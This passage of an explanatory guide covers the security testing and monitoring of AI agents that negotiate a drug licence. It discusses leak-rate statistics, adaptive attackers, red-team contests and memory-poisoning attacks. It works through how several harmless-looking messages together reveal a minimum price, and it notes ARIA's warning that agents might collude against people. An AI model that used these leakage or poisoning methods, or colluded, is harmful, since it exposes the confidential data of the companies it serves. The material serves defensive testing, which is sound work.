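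| Clean test messages | Upper limit on the leak rate, with 95% confidence | Chance of a leak in 500 messages at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1% |

The company could test whole negotiations instead. After 3,000 negotiations with no failures, the 0.1% limit would apply to each negotiation, but at 500 messages per negotiation, the test would require 1.5 million messages.

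A single leak in 3,000 messages raises the limit to about 0.16%. If the company then repairs the fault, it has to start the count again, because the earlier runs tested a different system. If the judge catches only 80% of leaks, 3,000 apparently clean runs count as only 2,400, and the limit is 0.125%.

The runs must also be independent. Sending one question 3,000 times tests little more than that question. Nguyen and Husain ran each combination of wording and model three times at a temperature of 0.2, where a model's answers vary little. Even if all 75 trials of an attack were independent, a perfect score would show only that the failure rate was below about 4%.

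Repeating a test is less useful for ordinary software. A data room that rejects a revoked token once will normally reject it again in the same circumstances. The tester should change the circumstances instead, for example by disconnecting the revocation server or presenting the token through a second agent.

### Attackers who adapt

Neither the 0.1% nor the 39% covers an attacker who studies the defence, because both assume that future messages resemble the test messages. Suppose one wording in a million defeats the company's filter. A test of 3,000 random wordings has about a 0.3% chance of including it. An attacker who finds that wording can use it every time, and the leak rate for those messages is then close to 100%.

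Contests give some idea of what determined attackers can do. In spring 2025, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* offered $171,800 to people who could make anonymous AI agents misbehave. Britain's AI Security Institute and three AI companies paid for the prizes. Gray Swan reports that the contestants broke every model, with between 1.47% and 6.49% of attacks succeeding. Those models are old now, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The more lasting finding is that attacks designed for one model often worked on others, so an attacker can practise on a public model before approaching the drug company's agent.

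The company should give its testers the filter, the policies and the design documents, and pay them for each leak they find. If they find none, the company can report how much effort they made, such as "four specialists found no leak in three weeks", but it can't convert that into a probability of a leak. The testers also need a strong model, because an agent that holds firm against a weak opponent may concede too much to a better one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees' agents traded real belongings and the more capable agents bought for less and sold for more.

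If the developer keeps adjusting the agent until it passes the same 3,000 test messages, the final score shows mainly that the agent suits those messages. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which examines tests of agents that do security work, argues that researchers should distrust benchmarks as much as any other security claim. The drug company can keep some of its tests from the developer and use them only once.

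### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the company's agent sends the manufacturer three messages over two weeks.

| Day | What the message says | Why a filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The company has spent £1.6 million on developing the medicine | It supports the asking price |
| 9 | The company's standard margin is 25% over cost | It describes general policy |
| 16 | The board accepts the standard margin but nothing lower | It explains why the company rejected an offer |

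Any one of these is harmless, but together they reveal the minimum price, which is £1.6 million × 1.25 = £2.0 million. The enclave, the token checks and the log can all work correctly while this happens, and a filter that reads each message separately will also pass its test. The tester has to read everything the manufacturer received during the deal and try to work out the minimum price from it to find the fault.

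Limits on separate channels can fail in the same way. Suppose the mediator allows three yes-or-no price comparisons, and the agent may send one of 11 prices in each round. After two rounds, the manufacturer could have seen any of 2³ × 11² = 968 different sequences of answers and offers, slightly fewer than the 1,024 possible minimum prices. A third round raises this to 10,648, enough in principle to identify the minimum exactly. This can happen even if the mediator and the agent each keep to their own limit, so the platform needs a single limit that covers both.

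*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. In MINJA, one such attack that Chu cites, attackers used only ordinary queries to plant false entries in an agent's memory, with a 98.2% success rate. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but given this gap, the drug company probably has to write its own multi-week tests.

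Chu also argues that a control in one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another layer. Attestation, for example, can't detect a persuasive lie in an offer. An attack that crosses several layers may still trigger a control in one of them. This is a reason to keep controls in several layers, but it doesn't prove that they cover every attack.

A proof that the parts are secure together would need the following steps.

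1. Describe an ideal platform, in which a perfectly honest third party receives both companies' secrets and gives each only the agreed results. For the licence, these might be the offers, the final price and the grade for the formula.
2. Show that an attacker learns nothing more from the real platform, even by combining its messages, refusals, delays, bills and logs over the whole deal.
3. Show that every assumption one part makes is something another part guarantees. The message filter assumes that no message can bypass it, for instance, so the network controls have to ensure this.
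4. Add up the remaining risks. If part i departs from its ideal behaviour with probability at most εᵢ, the total for k parts is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

If each of five parts has an error rate of at most 0.01% per message, the total is at most 0.05% per message, or 25% over 500 messages. Cryptographic parts can have far smaller error rates. The language model is the difficult part because nobody can define exactly how an ideal agent would discuss a licence. A proof can avoid this problem by assuming that an attacker controls the model and counting only what the surrounding software permits. The platform would then have to restrict free text about costs and margins, which would make the agent a less useful negotiator.

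### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) puts Scaling Trust's budget at £49.8 million, including about £10 million for a public testing ground called the Arena. This appears to be the best-funded effort to test secure dealings between agents, though others are larger in number of people or negotiations. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* reports a pool of more than 23,000 human attackers, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* mentions a competition with over 180,000 negotiations between agents. The Arena is meant to combine commerce and attack.

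In its programme thesis, ARIA treats secure coordination as a separate problem from making agents intelligent and aligned with their users. It expects progress on coordination even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents, which fits the principle of treating the model as untrusted. The programme funds open-source tools that turn a user's vague wishes into a security policy, negotiate a shared policy with another agent, choose a suitable protocol and report back. It also funds research to replace some test results with proofs. ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs webinar 1* warns applicants that this is not an AI safety programme and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage.

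The thesis describes two kinds of test, benchmarks and challenges. A benchmark measures one skill, and anyone can run it at home. A challenge brings several agents together, each with a task and a security policy. Judges score usefulness and security separately, because an agent could avoid leaks by never talking to anyone, but it would then fail at its task. Some teams enter as attackers, whose only aim is to make other agents break their policies. ARIA plans to enter a basic agent and a basic attacking team of its own for comparison.

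In one proposed challenge, two agents earn points for finding the entries their private lists have in common and lose points if either learns anything else. The best solution is private set intersection, a known cryptographic method that does not appear in the rules. The drug company and the manufacturer could use this method to find out which suppliers they share without showing each other their lists.

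ARIA's plans have since become more ambitious. The Arena will be a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, while attacking teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are building it. The original tender gave a launch date of October 2026, but ARIA now expects to open it in early 2027. ARIA has published an initial specification, so companies can study the design, but there are no results for them to use yet.

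The results will need careful interpretation. In its tender, ARIA tentatively offers £250,000 in prizes each quarter and £1 million for each season, so someone who finds a way to steal formulas worth far more may keep it secret. ARIA does not promise to equalise contestants' computing budgets, so a high score may partly reflect a larger budget. It also expects attacks on the Arena itself, such as false identities that distort the rankings and theft of other teams' code.

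ARIA leaves open several questions that also matter to the drug company, including whether agents can safely talk in ordinary language or need a restricted format, and how to turn success in a challenge into safe use outside it. It also warns that agents skilled in cryptography might collude against people, and that early versions could leak information if widely adopted.

ARIA lists 14 short preparatory projects, completed between December 2025 and February 2026. One of them, Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, reports that agents who don't trust each other could negotiate useful agreements and write them as smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out agreements automatically. Marro gives no success rates. The claim that nobody can undermine this kind of enforcement is too strong for a licence, because a smart contract can release a payment but can't observe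 whether the manufacturer's chemists are using a formula they promised to forget.

ARIA also funded Bottazzi and Park's study of how agents respond to attestation. The drug company will face one of that study's difficulties when it runs its acceptance tests, because a real enclave hides the messages that testers need to read. A test version that lets people read the messages has a different hash from the version that will handle the real formula, so someone must confirm that the two versions differ only in whether the messages are readable.

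### What to watch after launch

Test results apply only to the version of the system that the company tested. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends recording with every test the agent's version, hashes of its prompts and policies, and its list of tools. Software can compare this record with the running system each day and report any difference.

| What to watch | Warning sign | First response |
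|---|---|---|
| Questions to the mediator | Each budget the manufacturer enters halves the remaining price range, or several of its agents ask related questions | Stop answering and ask the manufacturer to explain |
| Granted permissions | The agent has 19, compared with 12 at launch | Withdraw those it doesn't need and test the new combinations |
| Attestation evidence | The nonce is old, or the chip's firmware lacks a security fix | Send no secrets until new evidence passes |
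| Model version | The hash has changed, or the provider has announced a replacement | Keep the old version or repeat the tests |

Each permission added to an agent forms a new pair with every permission it already has, and any new pair might let the agent read a secret and send it out. Twelve permissions make 66 pairs, and 19 make 171.

The old model's leak rate doesn't apply to a new model, even if the provider calls the change a minor improvement. The company could start with 300 messages, which would probably reveal a leak rate above 1%. But it should complete the full set, including the attacks by specialists, before giving the new version the formula.

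Markers can stay in the live system as alarms. The company might store a false formula that no task requires and have software watch for anyone opening or sending it. The company must keep the file well away from the agent's normal work, or the agent might offer the manufacturer a medicine that doesn't exist.

### When to stop the service

Someone should decide the stopping rules before launch, and software should apply the urgent ones, since a leak may begin at night. A suspicious series of questions or an expired attestation is a reason to pause one negotiation. The operator should stop the whole service if any of these things happens:

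- A marker appears anywhere it shouldn't.
- Altered software receives a key.
- A revoked token still works after its ten minutes are up.
- Deleted data becomes readable again.
- The two companies hold different hashes for the same log entry, and nobody can explain why within an hour.
- The emergency stop fails in a drill.

*SoK* recommends regular drills in which staff create a harmless fault, such as a prompt that sends the agent into an endless loop, and time the automatic stop. If the stop takes four minutes and the agent sends three messages a minute, the agent will send 12 more messages after the alarm, which could be enough to reveal much of the minimum price. One message can reveal the formula, so a fast stop can't replace human approval of that message before the agent sends it.

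When the service stops, the platform should block outgoing messages and revoke every token, but keep the logs and encrypted memory for investigators. The service should restart only after investigators have found the cause, the provider has fixed it, and the repaired version has passed the test that the earlier version failed and a new set of leak tests.
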